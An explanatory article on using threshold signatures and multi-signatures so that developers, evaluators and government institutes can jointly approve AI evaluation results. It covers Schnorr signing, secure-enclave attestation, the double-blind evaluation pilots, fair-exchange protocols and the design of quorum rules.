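# Threshold signatures and multi-signatures for joint approval of AI evaluation results

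## What is a joint signature on an evaluation result, and why would anyone want one?

A joint signature on an AI evaluation result is cryptographic evidence that several organisations approved the same published result. An AI evaluation tests what a model can do or how it behaves, for instance whether it will explain how to make a nerve agent. Usually one organisation runs the test and announces the score, so readers' trust in the score depends on how much they trust that organisation. A joint signature lets a reader confirm, with a short calculation, that enough members of an agreed group approved the exact text they are reading and that nobody has altered it since.

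Suppose five parties want to approve an evaluation result jointly. A developer, D, has trained a model and keeps its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) secret. An evaluator, E, owns a test and keeps the questions secret. G1 and G2 are government AI institutes from different countries, and N is a technical body with no stake in the score. The five agree that a result is jointly approved once any three of them have signed it. This condition is their approval rule, and any set of parties large enough to satisfy it is a quorum. Cryptographers write such a rule as "t of n", where t is the number of parties needed to sign and n is the number who hold keys, so here t = 3 and n = 5. The parties sign a result statement, which is a fixed string of bytes containing the result and the facts that tie it to one model, one test and one run.

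D and E have reasons to distrust each other. If E sends its questions to D's servers, D holds them in plain text, and they may end up in the next model's training data, by design or by accident. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Xu and others that found strong evidence of benchmark data in the training of roughly half of 31 models. If D instead gives E the model's weights, D risks its most valuable property.

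Outsiders have little reason to take D's word. The same report cites Singh and others, who showed that one leading lab tested 27 private variants of its model on the public ranking Chatbot Arena and then published the top scorer. E's word alone may not satisfy outsiders either, since an evaluator can depend on the developer for access or money. A doubtful reader could normally wait for someone else to repeat the test, but nobody outside can do so when both the model and the test are secret. The reader then has to rely on the word of those who were inside, so it matters a good deal how many of them vouched for the result and whether they can take it back.

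### Hashes, key pairs and signatures

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, often 256 bits, called a hash. The same file always gives the same hash, but moving one comma in the file changes the hash completely. With a good hash function, it is practically impossible to find two files with the same hash, so the hash can stand in for the file.

A key pair consists of a private key, which its owner keeps secret, and a public key, which the owner publishes. Computing the public key from the private one is easy, but the reverse would take even the fastest computers far too long to be practical. To sign a message, the owner combines the private key with a hash of the message. Anyone who has the public key can check the signature, and the check fails if the message has changed.

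*Novel Applications of Cryptography in Digital Communications* (Omura, 1990) explains why a digital signature cannot be a fixed mark like a scanned autograph. If the signature were the same string every time, anyone could copy it onto another document. The signature therefore has to depend on both the message and a secret that only the signer has.

A shared secret can't replace a joint signature, because anyone who holds the secret can forge messages with it. *Key Management Strategies for Safeguards Authentication and Encryption*, by Coram, Hymel and colleagues, describes four generations of a device that Sandia National Laboratories built for international inspectors, who attach it to containers of nuclear material at sites whose operators they do not trust. In the earliest version, the device and the inspectorate held the same secret key. The inspectorate could have forged the device's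 messages, so it could never prove to anyone else that a message was genuine. The next version had its own key pair and destroyed the private key if it detected tampering.

The operator could still forge messages, because the device sent its public key to headquarters over the operator's network. The operator could replace that key with its own and sign false messages that passed every check. Sandia fixed this by having a trusted authority sign the device's public key before the device went into the field. Readers of a signed evaluation result likewise should trust the signature no more than they trust that the public key belongs to the claimed signer.

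### The Schnorr signature

Both of these accounts describe signing as encrypting the hash with the private key. That description fits RSA, an older scheme, but not the Schnorr signature, which is the basis of several joint signing methods.

Schnorr's scheme works in a group, for example the whole numbers under multiplication modulo a large prime, or the points of an elliptic curve. Everyone agrees on an element g whose powers repeat after q steps, where q is a very large prime, so arithmetic on exponents is done modulo q. Computing g^s from s is quick, but recovering s from g^s is the discrete logarithm problem, which no ordinary computer can solve in a useful time for well-chosen groups.

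1. The signer picks a random private key s and publishes the public key Y = g^s.
2. To sign a message m, the signer picks a fresh secret random number r, the nonce, and computes R = g^r.
3. The signer hashes R, Y and m together. The output is a number c = H(R, Y, m), the challenge.
4. The signer computes z = r + cs (mod q) and releases the pair (R, z) as the signature.
5. A verifier recomputes c from R, Y and m, and accepts if g^z = R · Y^c.

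The check succeeds for an honest signature because g^(r + cs) = g^r · (g^s)^c = R · Y^c. The verifier learns neither s nor r, since z = r + cs is one equation with two unknowns.

Small numbers make the arithmetic easier to follow, although they offer no security. We work modulo 23 with g = 2, whose powers repeat after 11 steps. Let s = 7, so that Y = 2^7 = 128, which leaves a remainder of 13. Let r = 5, so that R = 32, which leaves 9. Suppose the hash is c = 3. Then z = 5 + 3 × 7 = 26, which leaves 4 modulo 11. The verifier computes 2^4 = 16 on one side and 9 × 13^3 = 19,773 on the other, which also leaves 16 modulo 23.

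The order of the steps prevents forgery. Because c is a hash of R, a forger must fix R before learning c. A forger who knew c in advance could pick any z and work backwards to an R that fits, without knowing s.

The nonce needs as much care as the private key, because anyone who sees two different messages signed with the same nonce can compute the key. Suppose the signer above uses r = 5 again for a second message, and this time the hash gives c = 8. Then z = 5 + 8 × 7 = 61, which is 6 modulo 11. Compared with the first signature, z has gone up by 2 and c by 5, so an observer knows that 5s equals 2 modulo 11 and can solve for the private key, s = 7.

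The scheme is useful to groups because step 4 contains only addition and a multiplication by c. D and E can each choose a nonce, multiply their two values of R together, and use the same challenge. The sum of their z values then passes the check against the product of their public keys. Plain addition is not safe, because a dishonest party can choose its key or nonce after seeing the other's, so practical schemes add steps to prevent this.

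### Multi-signatures and threshold signatures

In the simplest joint signature, each party signs the result statement separately and publishes its signature next to the others. Two kinds of scheme produce one short signature instead. In a multi-signature, every party generates its own key pair, and the scheme merges the signatures of those who approve. To check the merged signature, the reader needs the public keys of the parties that signed, and must count those parties to see whether they satisfy the approval rule. In a threshold signature, the group has a single public key, called the group key, and each of the five parties holds a secret piece of the matching private key, called its signing share. Producing a valid signature takes at least three shares, and any three will do. The reader can therefore confirm that the rule was met by checking the signature against the group key, though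 an ordinary threshold signature does not reveal which three parties took part.

### A precedent in nuclear test monitoring

A similar problem arose in arms control decades earlier. Gustavus Simmons, who headed the mathematics department at Sandia, worked on how the United States and the Soviet Union might verify a ban on nuclear tests by placing seismometers on each other's soil. The monitor, the country that owned an instrument, needed to know that the host, the country where it was installed, had not altered the readings. The host needed to read everything the instrument transmitted, because an encrypted stream could carry intelligence as well as seismic data. A signature meets both needs because it reveals any change to a message while leaving the message readable. Omura describes a version in which a tamper-proof module signs each block of data and sends it to both countries, and perhaps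 to a United Nations site as well.

But the monitor built the instrument and might have kept a copy of its private key. It could then forge a record of an explosion that never happened. A host caught testing could also claim that the monitor had forged the record, and no third country could tell who was lying.

Simmons (1988), in *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy*, answered this by chaining two or more authentication channels, so that each participant has to trust only the part it contributed. Forging a reading without detection would then require all the parties to work together. A party acting alone also can't weaken the others' confidence in the data. For example, if a host published its own key to make old readings look forgeable, the monitor's channel would remain intact. Outside arbiters can check the data too. A cruder version dates from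 the 1970s, when the contractor TRW designed a system for sensors in missile silos under the SALT II treaty. A Russian device encrypted each message, an American device encrypted it again, and the two sides released the keys after everyone had logged the messages.

In the five-party example, Simmons's rule would be five of five. This gives the strongest protection against forgery, but any single party can block a result by withholding its part. That hardly matters for a seismometer, which signs whatever it records, but an organisation might refuse to sign an embarrassing score. Under a three-of-five rule, two refusals cannot stop publication, though three parties could collude to sign a false result.

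Actual test-ban monitoring adopted a simpler form of signature. *Authentication of data for monitoring a comprehensive test ban treaty* (1996), a Sandia report, recommended public-key methods for regimes with many member states. By 2014, according to Sandia's *Authentication of Data from the International Monitoring System (IMS)* (2014), stations signed their data with keys generated inside a security token, and the International Data Centre excluded data with failed signatures from event detection. These signatures authenticate the source of the data but do not record any state's endorsement of conclusions drawn from them.

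Similar ideas now appear in AI policy. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) outlines a scheme that combines special verification hardware in data centres with a "mutually verified" data centre that can run computations on private data. It concludes that states could verify compliance with rules on AI development in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. Several governments would need to believe the results from such a facility, which is the situation G1 and G2 are in.

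### Secure enclaves and attestation

In AI evaluation, the counterpart to the sealed seismometer is a secure enclave, a protected environment inside a computer that keeps even the computer's operator from reading what happens there. In Trask and colleagues' account, the manufacturer burns unique secret numbers into each chip, and the chip derives a private key from them. The manufacturer also publishes certificates for the matching public keys, so that anyone can tell a real chip from an imitation. Each time an enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key and uses it to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory, so a cloud company that inspected the memory would find only scrambled data.

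Secrecy is of little use if the enclave is running the wrong program, so users check the program through attestation. As the machine starts, it hashes each layer of software before handing control to it, from the firmware up to the application. The hashes go into a report, the attestation, which the machine signs with a key rooted in the chip maker's hardware. Before sending any data, a user checks the signature, checks that the report is fresh, and compares the hashes with the expected ones. For the comparison to be useful, the user must know what software produces those hashes. Ideally, the source code is public and anyone who compiles it gets an identical file. The lowest layers, such as the processor's microcode, are closed, so the user has to trust the manufacturer for those.

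The cloud provider and the chip maker could still cheat, but only by colluding, so users can rely on the guarantee only as far as they trust the two not to collude.

### The pilots of 2024 and 2026

In 2024 the non-profit OpenMined tried the method with Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes the trial, which ran on an NVIDIA H100 enclave in Microsoft's cloud. The trial used the old open model GPT-2 in place of Anthropic's own models and five rows of a biology dataset in place of the institute's tests, so nothing in it was really secret. Both organisations reviewed, approved and signed the code before it ran, and the output went only to the researcher who had started the evaluation. The whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on one call. Moving the data, running the test and returning the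 result took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that.

Two runs with real secrets, both on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, followed in 2026. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced them for Google DeepMind on 27 August. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) went first and Singapore's AI Safety Institute second. AVERI used prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark maintained by the consortium MLCommons. These prompts came from a reserve set that no model had processed and covered weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. Singapore's institute used a private set of prompts designed to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore's context.

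The AILuminate run used a Google Cloud machine with an Intel processor that encrypts memory and an NVIDIA H100 in its confidential mode. Trask and colleagues give the general procedure, which OpenMined's software PySyft manages:

1. The developer gathers the weights and the code that runs the model. The evaluator gathers the prompts and the code for the test.
2. One of them starts the enclave and pays for it. This party can switch the enclave off but has no other special power.
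3. Each party requests the signed hash of the enclave's software.
4. If their programs have to fit together closely, the parties exchange mock versions of the model or the test to develop against.
5. Each party uploads its real assets and code, with secret passages blacked out if necessary. A software tool confirms that the hidden passages call only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out.
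6. Each party reviews the code and sends its approval to the enclave.
7. Once the enclave has both approvals, it runs the code and releases the result to one party or to both, as they chose when they submitted the code.

In the AILuminate run, AVERI encrypted the prompts, decrypted the outputs and had its own staff evaluate them. OpenMined adds that Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or responses in either run, and that neither evaluator could see the weights.

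Trask and colleagues openly report several ways in which the AILuminate run fell short of the ideal. Gemini's code relied on some proprietary components, so AVERI accepted that it could not have all of the code inspected or checked against the approved list. Outsiders cannot rebuild Google's enclave operating system exactly, because each build takes private signing keys as an input. Google's own services also sign and verify the attestation, so one company developed the model, supplied the computer and vouched for what the computer was running. An enclave is meant to protect its users from the cloud provider, but here the cloud provider was also the party under test. There is no sign that Google abused this position, but a sceptical foreign ministry would still notice it.

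### What a signature by the parties would add

The approvals in step 6 are messages to the enclave that authorise an upcoming run. The operators shut the enclave down after the run. The technical report does not describe the parties signing the result, and it publishes no score that they could have signed.

Suppose D and E finish such a run, and E announces that the model refused 71 per cent of dangerous requests, but D says the figure was 78 per cent. The attestation does not settle the dispute, because it covers the software and not the score. Having the enclave sign its output would tie the score to the attested program, and would be well worth doing. But that signature would not show whether E regards the test as properly run, or whether D confirms that the weights were those of the model it actually sells. If both had signed the result statement, neither could later publish a different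 figure without contradicting its own signature.

The signatures of G1, G2 and N add a separate safeguard because their keys depend on neither the chip maker nor the cloud provider. As long as the parties keep those keys outside the enclave, a flaw in Intel's hardware or a dishonest Google employee might corrupt the run but could not by itself produce their approval. The parties might not notice the corruption, however. An institute that never saw the prompts can vouch for little more than the procedure it observed, and if all three parties sign a wrong score, through carelessness or conspiracy, the signature will still pass every check.

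A joint signature takes negligible extra computing, but it adds to the work of coordinating people. Trask and colleagues found that this work, above all on legal agreements and code review, has replaced hardware as the main obstacle to secure double-blind evaluations. With a joint signature, at least three organisations must agree on the wording of a result as well as on the code that produces it.

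## What exactly does each party sign, and when?

Each party signs the result statement, and its signature covers nothing outside that statement. If D and E signed only the sentence "the model refused 71 per cent of dangerous requests", D could later attach it to a different model and E to an easier test. A fuller statement for the five-party example might look like this, with invented values and shortened hashes:

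```
purpose      joint-ai-evaluation/result/v1
meaning      procedure followed; publication approved
plan         hash 41c7...0be2
run          4
model        hash 9f2c...77e1
test         hash c05a...3d18
code         hash 2be8...a94f
attestation  hash 7d13...5c60
score        refused 710 of 1000
interval     68.1 to 73.7 per cent (95 per cent confidence)
date         2027-02-12
publish by   2027-02-26
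rule         3 of 5: D, E, G1, G2, N
```

The model and test hashes identify two secrets without disclosing them. However, anyone holding a candidate file can check whether it matches a plain hash by hashing the file. D could use this to confirm a suspicion that E had taken its questions from some existing collection. E can prevent this by adding a long random string to the test before hashing it and keeping that string secret.

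The attestation line is a hash of the enclave's report on its own software. Trask and colleagues have each user send the enclave a random challenge, which must appear in the report, so that nobody can pass off an old report as new. The rule line records which approval rule applied to run 4, because the five parties may later decide that two approvals are enough.

### Why the bytes must be identical

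To produce a joint signature, the five parties must sign exactly the same text, even if they already agree on every fact in it. In the Schnorr scheme, the challenge c is a hash whose input includes the message. If D's file has "71.0" where E's has "71", the two compute different challenges, and their contributions do not combine into a valid signature. With separate signatures, the mismatch is harder to notice because each signature is valid for its own signer's version of the text.

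It is safer for each party to build the statement from its own records and then compare hashes than for one party to draft the file and send it round, because a single drafter could make a change unnoticed. This requires a canonical encoding, a set of rules that gives any content exactly one form in bytes. The rules fix the field order, character set, line endings and date format. Counts such as 710 and 1000 work better than percentages because they need no rounding.

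The encoding must also never produce the same bytes for two different contents. If it ran the numbers together, run 4 with 710 refusals and run 47 with 10 refusals would both become 4710. A label or a stated length for each field prevents this.

### Purpose labels and run numbers

Someone can reuse a genuine signature in a context the signer never intended. For example, according to Blockworks' *$1.4B Bybit hack raises questions over Safe's transaction security*, anyone could take a transaction signed for one Ethereum-type network and replay it on another until a 2016 change added the network's number to the signed data. The purpose line prevents the same kind of reuse here. If the parties rehearse with dummy data, the rehearsal needs its own label, or someone could present its signature as approval of a real result.

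The run number distinguishes runs that match in every other respect. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) tested the same compressed Llama model on 500 questions from a general-knowledge benchmark, using three machine configurations. It scored 51.4, 52.6 and 48.6 per cent, and they attribute the differences to random sampling in the model's answers. A party free to choose among those runs could gain four points without changing the model. Numbering helps only if the parties number every run before it starts, so that a reader who sees "run 4" can ask what happened to the first three.

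### What the Attestable Audits prototype binds

Schnabl and colleagues built their prototype on Amazon's enclaves. The model's owner and the auditor each load encrypted files. The enclave runs the audit, hashes the model, hashes the audit code and data together, and signs both hashes along with measurements of its own software. It then publishes the signed record and the score in a public log.

The paper describes this record as binding the score to the hashes. In its pseudocode, however, the enclave attests only to the two hashes and publishes the score beside them as a separate item. If the pseudocode were implemented literally, whoever carries the output to the log could change the score without invalidating the attestation. Adding the score to the attested data would fix this, and the protocol already does so in a later stage, when users query the audited model.

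The prototype also has no run number, date, uncertainty or approval rule, the last because it has no group of approvers. Schnabl and colleagues acknowledge that a real deployment would need protection against replay. Without the uncertainty, a reader might believe two results differ when the data cannot support that conclusion. In one of their tests, the model gave toxic replies to 12 of 500 prompts (2.4 per cent) at one level of compression and to 10 of 500 (2.0 per cent) at a harsher one, but the 95 per cent interval around the first figure runs from about 1.4 to 4.2 per cent.

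The enclave had too little memory for the full model, so the test used a compressed one. The uncompressed model, run on a graphics processor with different settings, scored 58.9 per cent on the general-knowledge test. The compressed model has a different hash from the original, so a separate attested step links the two hashes. D would need a similar link if the evaluated weights differed at all from the ones it sells.

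*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) proposes a record closer to the sample statement. It contains hashes of the submitted document, a cleaned-up version of that document, the full model input and the output, plus the software measurement and a timestamp from an outside authority. The enclave signs this record together with the output itself. An outside timestamp would also improve on the sample's date line, which only the parties themselves currently vouch for.

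### Three things a signature could mean

Bicakci notes that attestation does not certify that a decision is good, and the design keeps the human panel's funding decision in a separate record. Signatures by organisations need similar care, because "approved" could mean at least three things.

A signer may be confirming that the run followed the agreed procedure, using the right model, test and code in an enclave whose report is valid. G1 can confirm this without seeing any prompts. A signer may instead be consenting to publication, and D might consent even while thinking the test is poor. Or the signer may be accepting the conclusion, for instance that a 71 per cent refusal rate makes the model too dangerous to release. No one can responsibly accept the conclusion without studying the questions and how E graded the answers.

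If the statement doesn't say what a signature means, each side will pick the reading that suits it. E could quote D's signature as an admission, and D could advertise G1's as a government's verdict that the model is safe. Plain wording helps. *Designing for Secure Enclave Collaboration* is a designer's account of interviews and workshops with AI labs, non-profits and researchers between 2021 and 2023. It reports that collaborations struggled even when the enclave worked as intended. Participants found the low-level guarantees hard to interpret and were unsure how the agreed policies would be enforced.

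The parties must sign identical bytes in a joint statement, so they cannot each tick a different box, and every signature has to carry the same meaning. The sample therefore covers only procedure and publication, which all five can judge. Acceptance of the conclusion can go into a second statement that contains the hash of the first and has its own purpose label. If only E and G1 accept the conclusion, they fall short of a quorum but can still publish ordinary signatures under their own names.

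### Before the run, sealed, or after reading

Under a three-of-five rule, any three parties can block a result by refusing to sign, since the other two are too few to approve it. They can refuse because they dislike the score only if they see it before signing.

| When they sign | What they sign | Who can block an unwelcome score |
|---|---|---|
| Before the run | A plan: model, test, code and terms of publication | No signer; only someone who can stop the enclave or intercept its output |
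| After the run, score sealed | A statement with the score hidden behind a hash | Any three, but without knowing the score; later, anyone who alone can open the seal |
| After reading the score | The full result statement | Any three, knowing the score |

The approvals in the Gemini pilots belong in the first row. The parties sign before the score exists, so they can't reject a score they dislike, but they can't vouch for it either. The enclave has to sign the score, so readers must again trust the chip maker and the cloud provider for the number that interests them most. The party that hosts the enclave can also switch it off, but it would have to guess the score as long as the score stayed inside.

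For a sealed result, the enclave computes the score, joins it to a long random string and releases only the hash of the two. Without the random string, a laptop could find a percentage score with one decimal place almost instantly by hashing all 1,001 possible values. Once a quorum has signed, the enclave releases the score and the string, and readers check them against the signed hash. The enclave should send them to all five parties or to a public log, because if only E received them, E could suppress a result that the quorum had already signed.

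However, parties who sign a result without seeing it cannot catch mistakes in it. In Schnabl and colleagues' main run, accuracy was 51.4 per cent, but it would have been 57.4 per cent if they had excluded answers that their software could not parse. A signer who could read the result might ask about the six-point difference.

Signing after reading allows such questions, but it also lets D and two allies suppress a bad score. The parties can make suppression harder to hide by signing and publishing a plan before the run, with a deadline for the result. If no result for run 4 appears by the deadline, outsiders know that a run is missing. Bicakci similarly recommends putting a signed list of approved configurations in a public log, so that an agency cannot change its policy after the fact. A published plan followed by signatures after reading seems the best arrangement for the five parties,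 because it preserves the right to refuse but makes a refusal visible. The plan line in the sample also ties the result to what the parties promised.

### The last signer

Suppose E and G1 have read the result and sent their partial signatures to D, which is acting as coordinator. D can add its own and finish the signature today, wait until after a product launch, or never finish it. Until D finishes, E and G1 have nothing they can publish as a joint approval. They also cannot withdraw their partial signatures, so if they discover an error the next morning, D can still complete the signature on the faulty result.

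The three-of-five rule removes part of this power. If D stays silent, E and G1 can form a quorum with G2 or N instead, so D can delay the result but not block it. In FROST, they may have to repeat the signing rounds with the new group. The publish-by line limits the rest of D's power. If the parties declare that a signature counts only when it appears in a public log by that date, D cannot withhold a finished signature and use it later.

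When there are only two parties and both must sign, no such workaround exists. Cryptographers have studied this case as fair exchange, in which either each party gets the other's signature or neither does. *Contract Signing, Optimism, and Advantage*, by Chadha, Mitchell and colleagues, restates the basic result that no two-party protocol with a fixed number of messages can be fair.

To see why, suppose the last message goes from D to E. D receives nothing after it, so D must already have everything it needs. If E still needs the message, D can cheat by withholding it. Otherwise, they can drop the message, and the same argument applies to the one before it. Repeating the argument removes every message, so no exchange takes place. Protocols that release the signatures a little at a time can approximate fairness, but they take many messages and usually assume that both sides have similar computing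 power. *A fair protocol for signing contracts* concludes that contract signing needs a trusted third party and limits that party to acting as a judge whom honest signers never call.

### Optimistic exchange

Protocols that use the third party only when something goes wrong are called optimistic. Asokan, Shoup and Waidner, in *Optimistic Fair Exchange of Digital Signatures*, designed one that works with ordinary Schnorr signatures. With N as the third party, and in the order of steps that *Optimistic Fair Exchange in a Multi-user Setting* sets out, an exchange between D and E could run as follows:

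1. D makes its signature (R, z) but sends E only R. It adds a copy of z encrypted with N's public key, and a proof that the encrypted number is the right one.
2. E checks the proof and sends D its own complete signature.
3. D sends z, and both sides are done. N has heard nothing.
4. If D keeps z back, E takes the encrypted copy to N and shows that it has kept its side of the bargain. N decrypts z and gives it to E.

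The proof is possible because E can calculate g^z without knowing z. In the small example from the previous section, R · Y^c came to 16 modulo 23, so D proves that 2 raised to the encrypted number is also 16 modulo 23. In a group of realistic size, E could not work out z from this, but E knows that N can recover z.

Under Asokan and colleagues' protocol, either side can also have the third party end the exchange fairly at any time, so neither has to wait indefinitely for the other. E ends up with D's actual signature, whereas some earlier schemes left the injured party with only an affidavit.

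Chadha and colleagues proved that in any fair and timely optimistic protocol, a signer who waits before calling the third party gives the other side an advantage. In their example, a stockbroker holds a buyer's commitment and uses the waiting time to look for cheaper shares. If she finds none, she tells the third party that the buyer never replied, and cancels. D could likewise wait to see a rival's score before deciding whether to complete or abort. A protocol can at most prevent D from proving to outsiders that it has this choice, so that D cannot use E's commitment to bargain with them. In practice, E can protect itself by going to N quickly.

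Larger groups need more messages. *Pessimism of the Will, Optimism of the Intellect* (2024) describes the Baum-Waidner protocol for signing contracts, in which n parties exchange successively stronger promises over n + 1 rounds, and only the last promise counts as a signature. The five parties would need six rounds, but the protocol solves a harder problem than theirs because it assumes that everyone must sign. For a result meant for the public, a second possible quorum and a publication deadline are usually enough.

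### The enclave as coordinator

The enclave could also act as coordinator. Each party would send it an encrypted partial signature, and once it had three, it would combine them and send the finished signature to everyone. This way, no party would see the others' partial signatures before committing its own. The private keys would stay outside the enclave, so a compromised enclave could leak or withhold the partial signatures on this statement but could not sign a different one.

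The parties would have to check the combining program's attestation before sending anything, as they do for the evaluation. They would also have to guard against the enclave's host, who cannot read the messages but can block them. If D were the host, it could let its own copy through and then disconnect the machine.

Avoine, Gärtner and colleagues (2004), in *Reducing Fair Exchange to Atomic Commit*, analysed a similar arrangement, in which each party has a tamper-proof module and the modules communicate only through hosts that may drop their messages. No method can guarantee fairness in this setting. In their solution, one module secretly picks a random number of rounds, and the modules release the goods only if every round succeeds. A host that cuts the connection too early stops the exchange for everyone. To cheat, it must cut the connection in the final round, without knowing which round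 that is. If the number is equally likely to be anything from 1 to 100, a host that picks one round to sabotage has about a one per cent chance of success.

A simpler arrangement is enough for the five parties. N, which has no stake in the score, could host the enclave, and the program could send the finished signature to several independent public logs at once. N could still block the result by switching the machine off, but the others could then sign again without the enclave.

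### When the screen and the signed bytes differ

All of this assumes that the signers know what they are signing. On 21 February 2025, thieves stole about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit. The FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) attributes the theft to North Korea. Bybit kept the money in a wallet that required three approvals, and the attackers obtained all three without stealing a key.

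Rivas, Santos and Sanz (2025) reconstructed the attack in *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*. The attackers had broken into the computer of a developer at Safe, the company behind the wallet software, and altered a script on the web page that Bybit's signers used. The page behaved normally for almost everyone else. When a Bybit signer approved a routine transfer, the script saved a copy of the transfer, put a different transaction in its place and sent that one to the signer's wallet to sign. It then restored the original details next to the new signature, so the page probably showed the other signers the transfer they expected. The transaction they had signed replaced the program controlling the wallet with one written by the thieves.

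Requiring three approvals did not protect against this, because all three signers relied on the same web page. According to Bybit, outside investigators found no sign that its own systems had been breached, so each signer's organisation could have passed a security audit that morning.

The signers could have noticed the change on their wallets' screens, but some hardware wallets cannot decode such a transaction, and those that can decode one show long strings of code in which the change was easy to miss. Bybit had also approved a similar-looking operation the month before. *What I Sign Is Not What I See* (2026) describes the display problem as a general weakness of wallets, which often show users fragments of what they are authorising. Safe's server had accepted a signature that did not match the transaction stored beside it, and Safe later added a check for this. Rivas and colleagues suggest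 that an internal service comparing each transaction with fixed policies might also have prevented the theft.

The five parties could make the same mistake if N set up a website where everyone clicked "approve". A tampered page could show 71 per cent while sending out a statement with 78 per cent. *Intent-Bound Authorization for Cryptocurrency Withdrawals Under Backend Compromise* (2026) proposes that independent signers each decode the exact bytes before approving them. For a result statement, each party would download the file, open it with software it had obtained separately, compute the hash on its own machine and confirm that its signing device showed the same hash.

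The parties should also recompute whatever they can from their own material. D can hash the model and E the test. G1, G2 and N cannot do either, but they can compare both hashes with the plan they signed before the run and rebuild the public parts of the enclave's software to check the attestation. They have an easier task than Bybit's signers did because the statement is thirteen lines of readable text. An official can check the score, the run number and the hashes of the model, test and code against a printed copy of the agency's own records in perhaps five minutes.

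## Whose approval should be required, and are separate signatures enough?

The three-of-five rule is one of several options. Requiring more signatures makes false approval harder but also makes results easier to block, so the strictest rule is not necessarily the safest. Under a t-of-n rule, t parties must collude to approve a false result, and n − t + 1 parties can block a result by refusing to sign. With five parties, these two numbers always add up to six, so raising one by one lowers the other by one.

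Three is also the lowest threshold that rules out two conflicting approvals by honest parties. Under a two-of-five rule, D and E could sign a statement that the model refused 71 per cent of requests in run 4 while G1 and G2 signed another that it refused 78 per cent, and both statements would be approved. Under a three-of-five rule, any two approving groups share at least one member, so conflicting approvals would require some party to sign contradictory statements about the same run.

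### How often a quorum is available

Suppose each party manages to sign before the deadline 95 per cent of the time, and one party's absence has no bearing on another's.

- All five are available with probability 0.95^5 = 0.7738.
- For any four, we add the five cases in which exactly one party is missing: 5 × 0.95^4 × 0.05 = 0.2036. The total is 0.9774.
- For any three, we add the ten cases in which exactly two are missing: 10 × 0.95^3 × 0.05^2 = 0.0214. The total is 0.9988.

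Out of 1,000 results, then, about 226 would miss the deadline under the all-of-five rule, 23 under four-of-five and one under three-of-five.

The first calculation assumed that signers are absent independently, which is reasonable for illness and power cuts but not for disputes between states. Suppose D and E are companies in G1's country, and for 5 per cent of the time that country's government forbids all three to cooperate with G2. If they are never absent for any other reason, each still signs 95 per cent of the time, but they are always absent together, and G2 and N cannot form a quorum without them. The three-of-five rule therefore fails 5 per cent of the time, about 43 times as often as in the first calculation. The all-of-five rule succeeds more often than before (86 per cent of the time instead of 77) because the absences coincide.

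Absences also depend on the score. A party is most likely to find a reason not to sign when the result embarrasses it, and outsiders probably care most about those results. The 99.9 per cent figure is therefore best read as an upper limit that applies only when no party minds the result.

### Blocs and vetoes

D, E and G1 can cause problems by cooperating as well as by staying away, because under a three-of-five rule they can approve any statement without G2 or N. A reader in G2's country might reasonably see such a result as one country's opinion, despite the three signatures. Raising the threshold to four would require the three to persuade G2 or N to sign, but any two parties, including D and E, could then block a result.

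The parties can instead write a rule that names particular signers, such as "D and E, plus any one of G1, G2 and N". Of the ten possible groups of three, only three satisfy this rule. The public bodies then cannot publish a figure for D's model without D's agreement, or for E's test without E's. However, D alone can block publication of a bad score. The rule also does not stop the bloc just described, since D, E and G1 satisfy it.

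Requiring G1, G2 and any one of D, E and N would stop that bloc, but would let either government suppress a result. A milder rule requires any three parties, including at least one of G2 and N. The only three parties that could not approve a result together are then D, E and G1. No party can block a result alone, though G2 and N can do so together. This milder rule works only if the parties can foresee where the alliances will form.

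| Approval rule | Fewest parties that can approve a false result | Fewest parties that can block a result | Availability, if absences are independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 5 | 1 | 77.4% |
| Any four | 4 | 2 | 97.7% |
| Any three | 3 | 3 | 99.9% |
| D and E, plus any one other | 3, including D and E | 1 (D or E) | 90.2% |
| Any three, including G2 or N | 3, including G2 or N | 2 (G2 and N) | 99.7% |

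The last rule looks better than a plain three-of-five rule for results that governments will read. It lowers availability by about 0.2 percentage points but removes the most obvious objection to the signature.

Such a rule is only as strong as the procedure for changing it. If any three parties could amend it, D, E and G1 could delete the condition about G2 or N and then approve a result. They could also skip the amendment and sign a statement whose rule line is "3 of 5". All five parties should therefore sign a founding document that contains the rule and everyone's public key, and readers should check each result against that document instead of relying on the statement alone. Amending the document should require at least as many parties as approving a result, under the same conditions, and preferably all five.

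### A list of ordinary signatures

The simplest way to implement any of these rules is to have each party sign separately with its own ordinary key. Boneh and Komlo, in *Threshold Signatures with Private Accountability*, call this the trivial accountable scheme. The group's public key is a list of all n parties' public keys, and its signature is a list of t individual signatures. Although the scheme is mathematically simple, Bitcoin wallets that need several approvals have long used it. In their example, a bank transfer needs approval from three of five executives. If the transfer turns out to be fraudulent, the signatures identify the three who authorised it.

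*Efficient Accountable Multisignatures* (Poelstra, 2015) describes a version of the same construction that publishes the keys together with a description of every set of signers allowed to approve. This version supports vetoes as easily as plain thresholds.

The signatures are small. A common choice is Ed25519, a Schnorr-like scheme that uses an elliptic curve. Each signature takes 64 bytes and each public key 32 (Bernstein, Duif and colleagues, 2017, *Ed25519*), so three signatures take 192 bytes and five take 320. The five hashes in the sample result statement would take 320 characters if written out in full, so five signatures take no more space than the hashes would.

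Checking them is also quick. Bernstein and colleagues' software needed 273,364 processor cycles to check one signature on Intel chips from 2008 to 2010, so five checks would take a little over half a millisecond on a single 2.4 GHz core from that period. Ed25519 also uses no fresh random numbers when signing, so a faulty random number generator cannot make it repeat a nonce.

A reader, or a program acting for one, checks a list as follows:

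1. Get the founding document from a trusted source and read the rule and the five public keys.
2. Test each signature on the list against those keys and the exact bytes of the statement. Discard any that fail.
3. Write down which party owns each key that passed, naming each party only once.
4. Compare the names with the rule.

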